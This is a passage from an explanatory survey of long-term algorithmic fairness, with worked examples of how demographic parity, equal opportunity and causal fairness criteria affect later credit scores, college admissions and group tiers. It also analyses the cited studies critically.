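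To get from individuals to a group, let π(x) be the share of the group with score x, and τ(x) the share of those people who get a loan. The change in the group's mean score is

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

People who are refused a loan keep their score, so they add nothing to the sum. If people with higher scores are more likely to repay, then for any number of loans, lending to the highest scorers is best for both the bank and the group's average score. That leaves only the acceptance rate to choose. Liu and colleagues call the graph of Δμ against this rate the outcome curve.

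Its slope at any point equals Δ(x) for the person at the cut-off. The curve therefore rises while the next borrower's repayment probability is above 2/3, peaks where it equals 2/3, and falls after that, ever more steeply. Here is an invented disadvantaged group, split into five bands of equal size:

| Repayment probability | Change in score per borrower | Bank's profit per loan | Acceptance rate if the bank lends down to this band | Change in group mean |
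|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | +52.5 | +0.50 | 20% | +10.5 |
| 0.75 | +18.75 | −0.25 | 40% | +14.25 |
| 0.60 | −15 | −1.00 | 60% | +11.25 |
| 0.40 | −60 | −2.00 | 80% | −0.75 |
| 0.20 | −105 | −3.00 | 100% | −21.75 |

Without a fairness criterion, the bank accepts 20 per cent of the group and the group's mean rises by 10.5 points. Any acceptance rate between 20 and about 61 per cent raises the mean by more. From 61 to about 79 per cent, the mean still rises, but by less than 10.5 points, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. At about 79 per cent, the gains and losses cancel and the mean stagnates. Above that, the mean falls, which they call active harm.

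### Demographic parity and equal opportunity on the curve

Suppose the advantaged group also has five equal bands, with repayment probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.94, 0.90 and 0.50. An unconstrained bank accepts 80 per cent of this group and 20 per cent of the other. Demographic parity requires the bank to accept both groups at the same rate. The bank will raise that rate as long as it earns more on the extra advantaged borrowers than it loses on the extra disadvantaged ones, so the rate depends on the size of each group.

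Going from 60 to 80 per cent, for example, the bank earns 0.5 on each extra advantaged borrower and loses 2 on each extra disadvantaged one. This pays if the first group is more than four times as large as the second. The other steps work the same way:

| Disadvantaged group's share of applicants | Common acceptance rate | Change in its mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 80% | −0.75 |
| 20 to 41% | 60% | +11.25 |
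| 41 to 77% | 40% | +14.25 |
| Over 77% | 20% | +10.5 |

So the same criterion, applied to the same people by the same bank, can produce either the best possible result for the group or a decline. A small minority fares worst because the bank sets the rate almost entirely to suit the majority. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that if lending to the disadvantaged group at the other group's usual rate would lower the disadvantaged group's mean, demographic parity lowers it whenever that group is small enough. Counterfactual fairness through ranks has the same effect because it approves the same people.

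If the disadvantaged group makes up a tenth of applicants in the invented example, a bank following equal opportunity would accept about 88 per cent of the people in each group who would repay. This requires lending to 73 per cent of the disadvantaged group, which raises that group's mean score by 3.2 points. An unconstrained bank would have raised it by 10.5 points, so equal opportunity causes relative harm, but the result is still better than under demographic parity, where the mean falls.

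Liu and colleagues give conditions under which equal opportunity is safer than demographic parity. They assume that the two groups' scores have the same distribution except that one is shifted downwards, that repayment rises linearly with the score, and that lending to everyone above the disadvantaged group's average would raise that average. Under these conditions, equal opportunity helps the group whenever demographic parity does, and for some group sizes it helps where demographic parity does active harm. Without such conditions, they found some cases where equal opportunity is safer and others where demographic parity is.

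Equal opportunity can also make a bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would have anyway, which demographic parity never does if the bank already favours the other group. This happens when repayment probabilities vary widely within the disadvantaged group. Suppose 30 per cent of its members have a repayment probability of 0.95 and the rest 0.05, while in the advantaged group 60 per cent are at 0.9 and 40 per cent at 0.6. The unconstrained bank lends to 30 per cent of the disadvantaged group and 60 per cent of the advantaged group, but these loans go to 89 per cent of the good borrowers (those who would repay) in the disadvantaged group and only 69 per cent in the advantaged group. If the disadvantaged group is a minority, the cheapest way to equalise the shares of good borrowers who get loans is to turn away some of those in the disadvantaged group, and that group's acceptance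 rate drops from 30 to about 23 per cent.

### What measurement error changes

So far the bank has known everyone's repayment probability. Suppose instead that it underestimates each probability in the five-band disadvantaged group by 0.15, and that this group makes up 30 per cent of applicants. The bank then estimates the best band's probability as 0.75, when it is really 0.90. Without a fairness criterion, the bank refuses the whole group, and the group's mean does not change. Under demographic parity, it accepts 40 per cent of the group, and the mean rises by 14.25.

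With correct estimates, demographic parity would have left this group only 0.75 points better off than the unconstrained bank would. With the error, the difference is 14.25 points. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that underestimating a group's scores lowers its acceptance rate with or without demographic parity, so a criterion has more room to help and is less likely to raise the rate too far. The same is true of equal opportunity under a further condition on the errors. But if the group in the example is only a tenth of applicants, the common acceptance rate stays at 80 per cent despite the error, and the group's mean score still falls.

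In the dispute over biased data, someone who believes that scores understate what a disadvantaged group can repay has a reason to favour these criteria that does not depend on any view about equality. Repayment records can support or undermine that belief.

### The FICO experiment

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. They compared Black people with non-Hispanic white people, and set the groups' shares of the population at 18 and 82 per cent. They defined default as falling at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. They used the usual score changes of 75 for repayment and −150 for default.

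When the bank lost 4 on a default for every 1 it gained on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score. Equal opportunity and plain profit maximisation both raised it by similar amounts. When the bank lost 10 for every 1, none of the rules lowered the group's average score. A bank with those losses needs a repayment probability of about 0.91 to break even, so it approves fewer people in both groups, and the approval rate they share under demographic parity is lower.

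The experiment uses real score distributions and repayment rates, but it assumes how people's scores change after a loan rather than observing it. It also treats falling behind on any account as defaulting on the modeled loan, though the two are different. The experiment shows that active harm can occur with realistic score distributions, but not that demographic parity has harmed Black borrowers anywhere.

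In *Not So Fair*, Jorgensen, Richert and colleagues (2023) ran a separate test with ordinary machine learning classifiers. They generated 100,000 applicants from the same data, 12 per cent of them Black, and trained each classifier once without a constraint and once under each of five fairness constraints. With gains of 75 and losses of 150, the unconstrained classifiers raised the Black group's average score. Most of the constrained classifiers lowered it, and demographic parity did worst. Only the constraint that equalises overall error rates did about as well as no constraint.

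The set-up explains much of this apparently strong support for pessimism about fairness constraints. A classifier trained for accuracy accepts anyone whose probability of repaying is above 0.5, but the borrower's break-even point is 2/3. The classifier therefore already lends to some people who lose on average by borrowing, and a constraint that extends lending to more Black applicants can only make this worse. The other versions of the experiment fit this explanation. With gains and losses of 100 each, the borrower's break-even point is 0.5, and four of the five constraints still left Black applicants worse off than no constraint. With gains of 150 and losses of 75, it drops to 1/3, and the differences between the constraints mostly shrank, though demographic parity remained the worst. Jorgensen and colleagues also tried populations in which the disadvantaged group was the majority. There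 the constrained classifiers came close to the unconstrained one, as the role of group size in the outcome curve would suggest.

### Aiming at the outcome directly

A bank that knows the outcome curve can find a good point on it without a fairness criterion. Liu and colleagues suggest that the bank should maximise the disadvantaged group's mean score while giving up no more than a fixed amount of profit. The bank then lends up to the peak of the curve, or as close to it as the profit limit allows. In the five-band group, lending to 40 per cent of the group instead of 20 takes the bank to the peak and costs it half its profit from that group.

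Schwöbel and Remmers (2022), in *The Long Arc of Fairness*, approve of this sequence, in which the decision-maker names an ethical goal, picks a measure of it and then models how each policy would affect that measure. They also identify two weaknesses in the work of Liu and colleagues, which treats the credit score as a stand-in for financial well-being and relies on a function, Δ(x), that is difficult to construct in practice. They add that the approach may suit a public institution better than a company, which usually plans over a shorter period and does not exist to change society.

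### When the fairer policy is also better for the lender

The outcome curve describes borrowers after one round of loans. Many of them will apply again, and the lender will then face a population that its own policy has changed. This is an example of performative prediction, in which using a prediction changes the population being predicted. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) restates the credit model by Liu and colleagues in those terms.

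Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, use this idea to ask whether a lender can lose by ignoring fairness. Their lender picks a cut-off for each group by minimising

(1 − λ) × lender's loss + λ × unfairness

on existing data, where λ is a fairness weight between 0 and 1. Each weight gives a policy that is efficient on those data, in the sense that any fairer policy would cost the lender more. The lender puts the policy into practice, the applicants' scores change, and the same applicants return to face the same cut-offs. Valdrighi and colleagues then compare policies again, judging each on the population it has produced. A policy is beaten if another one is at least as good for both the lender and fairness, and better for one of them.

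The central condition concerns an applicant from the disadvantaged group who is exactly at the lender's break-even point. If receiving a loan leaves this person, on average, in a state that costs the lender less than the state that follows a refusal, then every sufficiently small fairness weight, including zero, performs worse than some larger one.

Take the lender that earns 1 or loses 4, and an applicant at 0.8. The loan has an expected profit of zero, so it costs the lender nothing to make. Suppose that repaying would lift the applicant to 0.9. In the next round the lender would earn 5 × 0.9 − 4 = 0.5 on this person. If the applicant defaults instead, the lender refuses them next time and loses nothing further. The chance of repayment is 0.8, so the loan is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the lender in the next round, while a refusal is worth nothing. The paper's formula gives the same answer:

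loss from a default × (repayment probability after repaying − break-even probability) = 4 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.4

With these costs, the condition holds whenever repaying makes people better risks, because the lender can keep the borrowers who improve and drop those who get worse. Lending to applicants just below 0.8 loses almost nothing at first, and their future business is worth nearly as much as that of applicants at 0.8, so a slightly lower cut-off is more profitable.

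The fairer policy also has to remain fairer in the next round, and it does if fairness means few rejections. An applicant refused under the stricter policy cannot raise their score in this model, so the lender refuses them again. Under the more generous policy, the lender keeps accepting the same applicant if they repay, and at worst refuses them after a default.

### Raising the worst-off group or closing the gap

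Whether the result holds also depends on how the lender measures unfairness. Valdrighi and colleagues compare a Rawlsian measure, which is the rejection rate of the worse-off group, with an egalitarian one, which is the difference between the two groups' rejection rates. If a lender rejects 60 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other, the Rawlsian figure is 60 and the egalitarian figure is 40. If the lender then rejected another 10 per cent of the better-off group, the egalitarian figure would fall to 30 and the Rawlsian figure would stay at 60.

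A larger fairness weight never lowers either group's acceptance rate under the Rawlsian measure, but under the egalitarian measure it may lower the advantaged group's rate, and the lender then loses good customers from that group. The fairer policy does better only if the lender's gain on the disadvantaged group outweighs this loss, and only if the disadvantaged group doesn't then overtake the other and open a gap in the opposite direction. These extra conditions apply to demographic parity, the criterion that did worst in the experiments above, because it is the egalitarian measure with the gap reduced to zero.

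Valdrighi and colleagues simulated 500,000 applicants from the FICO data, 12 per cent of them Black. The lender earned 1 when a loan was repaid and lost 5 when the borrower defaulted. An applicant's score rose by 75 after repayment and fell by 150 after a default or 50 after a refusal. Under the Rawlsian measure, fairness weights up to about 0.2 lowered the lender's loss in the next round. Under the egalitarian measure, the lender did best with a weight of zero, because higher weights raised the cut-off for white applicants, who made up most of its business. At a weight near 0.4, their cut-off rose from about 600 to 700.

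They then varied the reward for repaying, using the Rawlsian measure:

| Points for repaying | Fairness weights below this are beaten | Cut-off for Black applicants at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | 550 |

With no weight on fairness, the cut-off was about 655 for Black applicants and about 600 for white applicants, because the model estimates repayment separately for each group. The fairer policy in the first row still requires Black applicants to score about 20 points higher than white applicants. The law may restrict separate cut-offs by race, so a lender might not be allowed to use any of these policies.

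These comparisons leave out the lender's losses on the first round of loans. This hardly matters just below the break-even point, where loans lose very little. It matters more when the cut-off falls by 75 or 100 points, and a lender that counted both rounds would probably lower the cut-off less.

Liu and colleagues set the score drop after a refusal at zero, rather than the 50 points used here, and say that the real effect of a refused application is small compared with that of a default. In this experiment, the choice affects whether a loan is good for the borrower, but not the lender's loss or the rejection rates, since the lender refuses the same people again either way. If a refusal leaves the score unchanged, a loan is better for the applicant's score above a repayment probability of 2/3, but that threshold falls to 0.44 if a refusal lowers the score by 50 points.

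### Gains that come from borrowers getting worse

Borrowers can end up worse off even when a lender's loss falls and it rejects fewer people. Valdrighi and colleagues constructed such a case, in which nobody's score can rise and a default lowers a borrower's score by 150 points. One lender counts profits and losses on its loans, while another counts mistakes and treats refusing someone who would have repaid as just as bad as lending to someone who defaults. Both start with a cut-off at a repayment probability of 0.5.

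As the fairness weight grew, both lenders lent to more Black applicants, many of whom defaulted and became less likely to repay in future. The lender that counted profits never gained from this, but the lender that counted mistakes did, and by its measure larger fairness weights worked better than small ones.

For example, if the lender refuses an applicant with a 0.5 chance of repaying, it has a 0.5 chance of being wrong, both now and in the next round. If it lends instead, a default might lower the applicant's chance of repaying to 0.3. Half the time, the applicant repays and stays at 0.5. The other half, they default, and the lender can then refuse them with only a 0.3 chance of being wrong. Its expected error in the next round falls from 0.5 to 0.4, because the applicants who defaulted are now more likely to default again, which makes their outcomes easier to predict.

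Equal opportunity, a fairness measure, can go wrong in a similar way because it counts only rejected people who would have repaid. If refusal damages people's finances more than a default would, a lender can improve its figures by refusing more people, because those refused would soon no longer repay a loan and so would not be counted.

### What decides the direction of the effect

Liu and colleagues warn against lending too much to a disadvantaged group, and Valdrighi and colleagues warn against lending too little. These warnings are compatible because they apply to different parts of the same curve. A profit-maximising bank stops at 0.8, before the group's average has reached its peak, so lending a little further helps the group and, in the next round, the bank. Demographic parity can force the bank to go much further, past 2/3, where each extra loan does more damage than the last.

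Counting both rounds brings the bank's interests closer to the borrowers'. Suppose again that repaying raises a person's repayment probability by 0.1, and that the bank adds up its profit over two rounds. It gains from lending to someone at p if

(5p − 4) + p × (5(p + 0.1) − 4) > 0

which holds above about 0.76. A far-sighted bank would therefore accept some of the people between 2/3 and 0.8 without any fairness criterion, though not all of them. For those between 2/3 and 0.76, what is good for the applicant still costs the bank money, and somebody has to decide whether it should pay.

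So the delayed effect of a fairness criterion on a group can be helpful or harmful. It depends on how far the criterion makes the bank lower its cut-off, and on how likely the people just below the present cut-off are to repay, which lenders can seldom tell from their records.

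## What causal fairness constraints do to later outcomes

Demographic parity and equal opportunity affect people's later credit scores by moving the lender's cut-off. Counterfactual fairness and related criteria constrain the forecast or the decision in other ways. To study the effects of these constraints, some researchers compare a person's later outcome with the one they would have had in the other group. Others compare the results of a constrained policy with the best results available without the constraint.

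### The same forecast with different futures

Zuo, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Lookahead Counterfactual Fairness*, apply the condition of counterfactual fairness to a person's later outcome, Y′, instead of the forecast:

P(Y′_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Y′_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here Y′ is the outcome after the person has responded to the forecast, for instance by studying harder.

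The example motivating the change is a loan applicant who would repay as a member of their own group but would default as a member of the other. A counterfactually fair lender makes the same decision in both cases. If it lends, the applicant's credit score later rises in the first case and falls in the second.

Their worked example has two equations:

- X = U₁
- Y = U₂ + X + A

In this example, A is 1 for the advantaged group and −1 for the disadvantaged group, and the groups are equally large. The most accurate forecast that ignores A is Ŷ = U₁ + U₂. People then try to raise their forecasts by improving U₁ and U₂. Zuo and colleagues assume they improve each factor in proportion to how fast the forecast rises with it. The forecast rises by 1 for each unit of either factor, so everyone raises both factors by 1 and their outcome by 2.

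For a person with U₁ = 0.2 and U₂ = 0.3, the forecast is 0.5 in either group, so it is counterfactually fair. The person's outcome rises from 1.5 to 3.5 in the advantaged group and from −0.5 to 1.5 in the disadvantaged group. Everyone improves by 2, so the gap of 2 due to A remains.

### When the gap can close anyway

Zuo and colleagues present this as a general theorem. If the outcome depends on a person's group, and their response depends only on their background factors and their forecast, then every counterfactually fair predictor violates the lookahead criterion. Such a predictor gives a person the same forecast in either group, so they respond the same way and end up with the same background factors, but their group still affects the outcome.

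The proof assumes that last part, which can fail. Suppose a course mark equals a student's preparation, minus 10 points for the disadvantaged group, and is capped at 100. Everyone's preparation starts between 60 and 80, and the forecast leads everyone to raise it by 50. Every student's preparation is then at least 110, so everyone in both groups gets a mark of 100. This case meets the theorem's stated conditions, yet the later outcomes are equal. The theorem also needs A to still affect the outcome after people respond to the forecast. This holds whenever A adds a fixed amount to the outcome, as in the example with U₁ and U₂.

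A weaker form of the exception appears in one of Zuo and colleagues' simulations, where the effect of A shrinks as people improve. In that simulation, the counterfactually fair predictor narrowed the average gap by 14 per cent. They reply that their theorem only rules out closing the gap completely.

The theorem also assumes that the groups respond alike. If students in the disadvantaged group have less time to study, the same forecast could widen the gap.

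### A forecast that closes the gap

For linear models, Zuo and colleagues construct a predictor that does satisfy the lookahead criterion. It uses C, the outcome the person would have had in the other group:

Ŷ = p₁C² + p₂C + p₃ + h(U)

The squared term makes the forecast rise faster with effort for people whose C is high. In any pair of otherwise identical people, the disadvantaged one has the higher C. To close the gap exactly, p₁ has to match how strongly people respond. In the example p₁ should be ¼, and one forecast that closes the gap is Ŷ = C²/4 + 0.75(U₁ + U₂). The 0.75 is chosen here so that the two versions of the person improve by the same total as before.

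| The person with U₁ = 0.2 and U₂ = 0.3 | In the advantaged group | In the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome now | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Counterfactually fair forecast | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Later outcome under that forecast | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Lookahead forecast | 0.44 | 0.94 |
| Later outcome under that forecast | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The lookahead forecast violates counterfactual fairness because it depends on the person's group. In a model like this one, where A adds a fixed amount, no forecast can satisfy both criteria, so an institution has to choose between treating the person the same now and giving them the same prospects later.

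The analyst also has to know how strongly people will respond. Under the paper's formula, if they respond half as strongly as assumed, half the gap remains. If they respond twice as strongly, the gap is the same size but reversed.

Zuo and colleagues compared three predictors on simulated data, the law school data that Kusner and colleagues used, and a set of loan applications. The protected attribute was sex in the law school data and gender in the loan data.

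| Data | Measure | Ordinary predictor | Counterfactually fair predictor | Lookahead predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Mean squared error | 0.036 | 0.520 | 0.064 |
| Simulated | Later gap | 1.296 | 1.296 | 0.000 |
| Law school grades | Mean squared error | 0.393 | 0.496 | 0.529 |
| Law school grades | Later gap | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.000 |
| Loan amounts | Mean squared error (tens of thousands) | 1.352 | 2.596 | 2.733 |
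| Loan amounts | Later gap | 11.75 | 11.79 | 0.001 |

In these tests, the counterfactually fair predictor left about the same gap in later outcomes as the ordinary one. On the simulated data, the lookahead predictor was far more accurate than the counterfactually fair one, because C and U together reveal a person's group and the latter is not allowed to use that information. In the law school data, the gap was only 0.026 on a grade scale from −4 to 4, so there was little to correct. A milder version of the lookahead predictor removed half of this gap, with about the same error as the counterfactually fair predictor (0.493).

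Zuo and colleagues calculated the later outcomes from an assumed response to the forecasts, without observing how anyone responded. The zeros in the table therefore confirm their algebra but are not evidence of how students or borrowers behave.

### Causal criteria based on what admission would do

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, by Nilforoshan and colleagues, concerns a college with a limited number of places. It sorts causal criteria into two families. One contains counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness, which block effects of race on the decision. The other consists of criteria about what admission would do for each applicant. They use potential outcomes: Y(1) is whether the applicant would graduate if admitted, and Y(0) is whether they would graduate, perhaps elsewhere, if rejected. The paper examines three of these:

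- *Counterfactual equalised odds*: the college admits the same share of each racial group among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not.
- *Counterfactual predictive parity*: among rejected applicants, the share who would have graduated if admitted is the same in each group.
- *Conditional principal fairness*: the college admits the same share of each group among applicants who have the same Y(0) and Y(1) and are alike in certain chosen characteristics.

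None of these three depends on what would have happened if an applicant had been of another race, so they avoid the dispute over whether that counterfactual makes sense.

### Why another policy is almost always better

One policy Pareto dominates another if everyone concerned finds it at least as good and somebody finds it better. It strongly dominates if everyone finds it better. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider people who value the admission of an applicant at

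P(the applicant graduates if admitted) + λ × (1 if the applicant is in the target group, otherwise 0)

The target group is one that the college has historically admitted too rarely, and λ is zero or more. Someone with λ = 0 cares only about the number of graduates, and a larger λ means caring more about diversity. Everyone ranks the applicants within a group in the same way, whatever their λ.

This agreement narrows the policies worth considering. If the college admits one applicant and rejects another from the same group who is likelier to graduate, swapping them raises the expected number of graduates and leaves diversity unchanged, so everybody prefers the swap. Any undominated policy must therefore set a cut-off within each group, based on the applicants' chances of graduating. With two groups and a fixed number of places, setting one cut-off also determines the other, so the college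 has only one cut-off to choose.

Counterfactual equalised odds requires equal admission rates across groups, both among applicants who would graduate if admitted and among those who would not. The college can choose a cut-off for each group to satisfy one of these conditions, but the other will then hold only by coincidence, and a slight change in the applicants would break it. To satisfy both, the college generally has to abandon cut-offs and reject some applicants while admitting weaker ones from the same group.

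Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, for almost every population, in a precise mathematical sense that excludes coincidental exceptions, every policy that satisfies counterfactual equalised odds, conditional principal fairness or path-specific fairness (which includes counterfactual fairness) has an alternative that strongly dominates it. They prove a similar result for ordinary equalised odds, which involves no counterfactuals, so the problem is not limited to causal criteria.

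Counterfactual predictive parity requires only one equality, and an efficient policy can sometimes satisfy it. But an efficient policy fails to do so in a common case, where the target group has a lower graduation rate. This has been proved for one family of distributions. Under a single cut-off for all applicants, rejected applicants from the target group would be less likely to graduate than other rejected applicants. To make these rates equal, the college has to raise the target group's cut-off so that it rejects stronger applicants from that group. It ends up with fewer students from the target group and fewer graduates than under the single cut-off.

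### How path-specific fairness can lead to a lottery

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants, a third of them in the target group, for a college that admits half. Race affects educational opportunities (E), which affect both academic preparation (M) and the test score. The college sees only race and the score. With λ set to ¼, they calculated the best policy under each of the five criteria. For each of these policies, another produced both more graduates and more students from the target group.

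In the most extreme result, the college had to give every applicant a 50% chance of admission, whatever their test score. This happened under counterfactual fairness and under a version of path-specific fairness that forbids race from affecting decisions through opportunities and the test score but allows it to affect them through preparation.

The paper's equations allow a rough estimate of how many fewer students graduate under the lottery. The lottery admits about 16,700 applicants from the target group, of whom about 8,300 graduate, and about 30,800 admitted students graduate in all. If the college instead took the top half of each group by test score, it would admit just as many from the target group, but nearly 11,000 of them would graduate, and the total would be roughly 38,000. The college could then admit slightly more of the target group and exceed the lottery in both target-group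 admissions and total graduates.

The reason for the lottery lies in the equation for the test score:

score = 50 + 4E + 4M + E × M + noise

Giving a target-group applicant the other group's opportunities raises E by 1, which raises the score by 4 + M. The college doesn't see M. An applicant with a given score might have almost any level of preparation, so the college knows almost nothing about the score they would have had in the other group.

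Path-specific fairness requires an applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance over all the scores they might have had in the other group. For the applicant with the highest chance, that average can equal the maximum only if every chance in it does, so every applicant in the other group must also have the maximum chance. Everyone else in the first group must then have a chance equal to an average over people who all have the maximum, so all applicants have the same chance of admission.

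If the file also contained age, and age was unrelated to race, the college could favour some ages over others, but it still could not use the test score.

The argument depends on the uncertainty about M. Without the term E × M, every target-group applicant would gain exactly 4 points, and the college could satisfy the criterion by setting that group's cut-off 4 points lower. Counterfactuals are also exact in the 60/70 example, where the test lowers every disadvantaged-group member's score by 10 points, in Ruth's case, where everyone keeps their rank, and in the additive law school model behind Fair Add. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such exact counterfactuals to be rare in practice. But a college that also measured preparation could calculate 4 + M for each applicant and correct each score individually, which would also avoid the lottery.

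The lottery result also depends on imposing the condition on each complete file. It does not apply to criteria that average over applicants, such as the one proposed by Nabi and Shpitser, although Nilforoshan and colleagues say that there are typically better policies than those that meet these criteria, too.

*Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters, 2023) gives a simpler case with the same result. In its example, a school grade reflects ability, a bias against one group, and luck. A student would have had different luck in the other group, so only a policy that ignores the grade is counterfactually fair. A college that subtracted the bias from the grade would violate the criterion, although that seems to be the obvious remedy.

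### How far this supports the case against working against the process

In their survey, Tang and colleagues define working against the data generating process as keeping certain causal effects of the protected attribute out of the prediction. They cite the admissions study as evidence that this can have unintended results, but that evidence is about a different kind of criterion. The three criteria they name are counterfactual predictive parity, counterfactual equalised odds and conditional principal fairness. None of them keeps these effects out of the prediction, and the college could satisfy them without any view about how race affects test scores.

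They could have cited better evidence from the same study, since the lottery follows from criteria that do block effects of race. But the lottery doesn't show that the constraint makes society less equal over time either, because the simulation covers one round of admissions, stops at graduation, and doesn't include anyone's children or neighbours. The example with U₁ and U₂ goes further in modelling how people respond, and in it the constraint left the gap unchanged. Together, the two studies show that blocking the effects of race can have serious drawbacks and doesn't always reduce later inequality, but they don't show that it generally increases inequality.

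Some causal criteria allow efficient policies. Enouen, Sun and Liu (2023), in *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms*, used the same admissions model and compared each group's graduation rate with what it would be if the college did not exist. A range of efficient policies satisfied their "no-worse-off" criterion, which is much less demanding than counterfactual fairness because it considers only the effect of the college's own decisions.

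### Whose preferences count

Pareto dominance depends on whose preferences the analyst counts. The people in the admissions model care only about graduates and diversity. If the model included one person who would rather have fewer graduates than let unequal access to test preparation influence admissions, the other policies would no longer dominate the constrained one, because that person would prefer it. The same would happen if someone ranked applicants within a group differently, for instance by favouring those who did well at poor schools. Nilforoshan and colleagues present a consequentialist alternative, in which the college chooses the policy with the best expected results and includes any concern for diversity in how it measures them. They concede that people's preferences are hard to find out.

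Jørgensen and colleagues agree that fairness belongs in the utility function, the measure of results that a policy is meant to maximise, but they don't want λ to be set by personal preference. They first ask which features would be legitimate grounds for a decision. They call a utility function fair if someone who knew those features could not achieve higher utility by also learning the protected attribute.

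Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with an employer who wants to maximise the number of satisfied customers. Parental leave reduces working hours, so the employer has a reason to guess from age and gender who will take it. If parental leave is the protected attribute, even a policy based on such guesses is counterfactually fair, because future leave doesn't affect the application. Counterfactual fairness is therefore too lax here, although it was too strict in the college example. They would instead adjust the utility function for the effect of leave on hours, so that the employer gains nothing by guessing.

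In their own college simulation, also with 100,000 applicants and half admitted, they treated the mathematics test as the legitimate feature. They then lowered the value of admitting a majority applicant by 0.07, which removed the incentive to use group membership in addition to the test score. The college admitted 13,114 minority applicants instead of 11,057, and 5,461 of them graduated instead of 5,067. The total number of graduates fell by only 97, from 25,670 to 25,573. Choosing the legitimate feature is still a moral judgement, because if they had chosen graduation, the original utility function would already have counted as fair.

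A defender of causal constraints can also refuse to treat fairness as one preference among others. Jørgensen and colleagues observe that constraining policies amounts to giving the forbidden ones a utility of minus infinity, which they see as a reason to state the utility openly. But someone who thinks applicants have a right not to lose a place because of their race could accept that description, since on that view no number of additional graduates makes up for violating the right. The college can then use Pareto dominance to see what it gives up by respecting the right, but not to show that the right doesn't exist.

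This defence works only if the criterion expresses what applicants are owed. The lottery makes that doubtful for path-specific fairness applied to every complete file. Jørgensen and colleagues hold that selecting a policy that seems less fair than another counts against a criterion. A well-prepared applicant from a poor school could fairly complain that the lottery ignored everything she had achieved, and her complaint doesn't depend on how many graduates the college wants.

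## What repeated decisions do to group differences

Lenders' decisions each year change who applies the next, so an analysis of one round cannot show whether the differences between groups eventually disappear. According to Valdrighi and colleagues, a central finding of research on long-term fairness is that imposing fairness at every round may fail to produce fairness over the whole period, or may even harm the disadvantaged group. The explanations vary by model and depend heavily on each model's assumptions about how people respond to decisions.

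### Tier balancing

In *Tier Balancing*, Tang and colleagues give each person a tier, H, which represents their socio-economic position. H is an unobservable number between 0 and 1 and equals the person's chance of repaying a loan.

The causal graph repeats the same variables at every time step. Within a step, a person's tier (H) and group affect the features in their file, and the tier determines whether they would repay (Y). The lender makes its decision (D) using the file, and sees a repayment record only for people it approved in the previous step. H, Y and D then affect the person's next tier. The lender may change its rule at each step, but the other mechanisms stay the same, because Tang and colleagues assume that society changes much more slowly than lenders make decisions.

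The next tier is

H′ = min(1, H × [1 + aD(2D − 1) + aY(2Y − 1)])

D and Y are each 1 or 0, so the terms in round brackets are either +1 or −1. aD measures how strongly the decision affects the tier, and aY measures how strongly the person's ability to repay affects it. Both aD and aY are at least 0 and below ½. The minimum keeps the tier from rising above 1.

With aD = 0.2 and aY = 0.1, there are four possible factors:

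| | Approved, would repay | Approved, would default | Refused, would repay | Refused, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| A tier of 0.6 becomes | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| A tier of 0.4 becomes | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

With these numbers, borrowers gain from a loan even if they default, whereas in the credit score model of Liu and colleagues, a default lowers a borrower's score by 150 points.

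The goal is for tier to be statistically independent of group after some number of rounds, so that both groups have the same distribution of tiers. Tang and colleagues define the goal in terms of the hidden tier because changing a recorded figure, such as income, does not by itself make a person better able to repay.

### Why one round is generally not enough

If a person's tier would be 0.6 in the advantaged group and 0.4 in the other, no decision can make the two tiers equal in one round, because the last two rows of the table have no number in common. To make them equal, the factor applied to 0.4 would have to be 1.5 times the factor applied to 0.6, but the available ratios are 1.18, 1.22, 1.29, 1.44, 1.57 and 1.86.

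Tang and colleagues prove a general version of this. If decisions and repayment both depend on group, one round can equalise the tiers only if either every person's two tiers stand in one of the available ratios or one of four special cases holds. When tiers can take any value between 0 and 1, the first condition has probability zero. The theorem formalises, for one model, the argument that a single intervention does not remove discrimination.

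The four special cases all rely on the cap at 1. In one of them, the lender approves everyone, everyone in the disadvantaged group would default, and everyone in the advantaged group would repay, but all the tiers are so high that they reach 1 anyway. With the numbers above, each disadvantaged person would need a tier of at least 0.91, so a whole group of people who each have at least a 91 per cent chance of repaying would have to default.

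The proof, however, requires every person to have the same tier as they would have had in the other group, whereas the goal requires only that the two groups have the same distribution. Suppose that aY is 0, that half of the disadvantaged group is at 0.4 and half at 0.5, and that half of the advantaged group is at 0.6 and half at 0.75. If the lender approves the whole disadvantaged group and refuses the whole advantaged group, half of each group ends up at 0.48 and half at 0.60. This meets the goal in one round, even if the person at 0.4 would have been at 0.75 in the other group. The result depends on a coincidence and an extreme policy, so one round is still unlikely to be enough in practice.

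### Perfect prediction and counterfactual fairness

If one round isn't enough, a lender might still get closer to the goal with each round. Tang and colleagues measure this progress by the average gap between the tier a person would have in one group and the tier the same person would have in the other.

A perfect predictor approves exactly those who would repay. It satisfies equal opportunity, but Tang and colleagues prove, under a simplifying assumption about how tiers are distributed, that it widens the gap between groups. The gap widens because the predictor rewards people who are already able to repay (a factor of 1.3) and penalises everyone else (a factor of 0.7).

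Suppose that anyone who would repay at the lower tier would also repay at the higher one. The person with tiers of 0.6 and 0.4 then has a 40 per cent chance of repaying whichever group they were in, which leads to a gap of 0.26. There is a 20 per cent chance that they would repay only in the advantaged group, which leads to a gap of 0.50, and a 40 per cent chance that they would default in both, which leads to a gap of 0.14. On average, the gap grows from 0.20 to 0.26.

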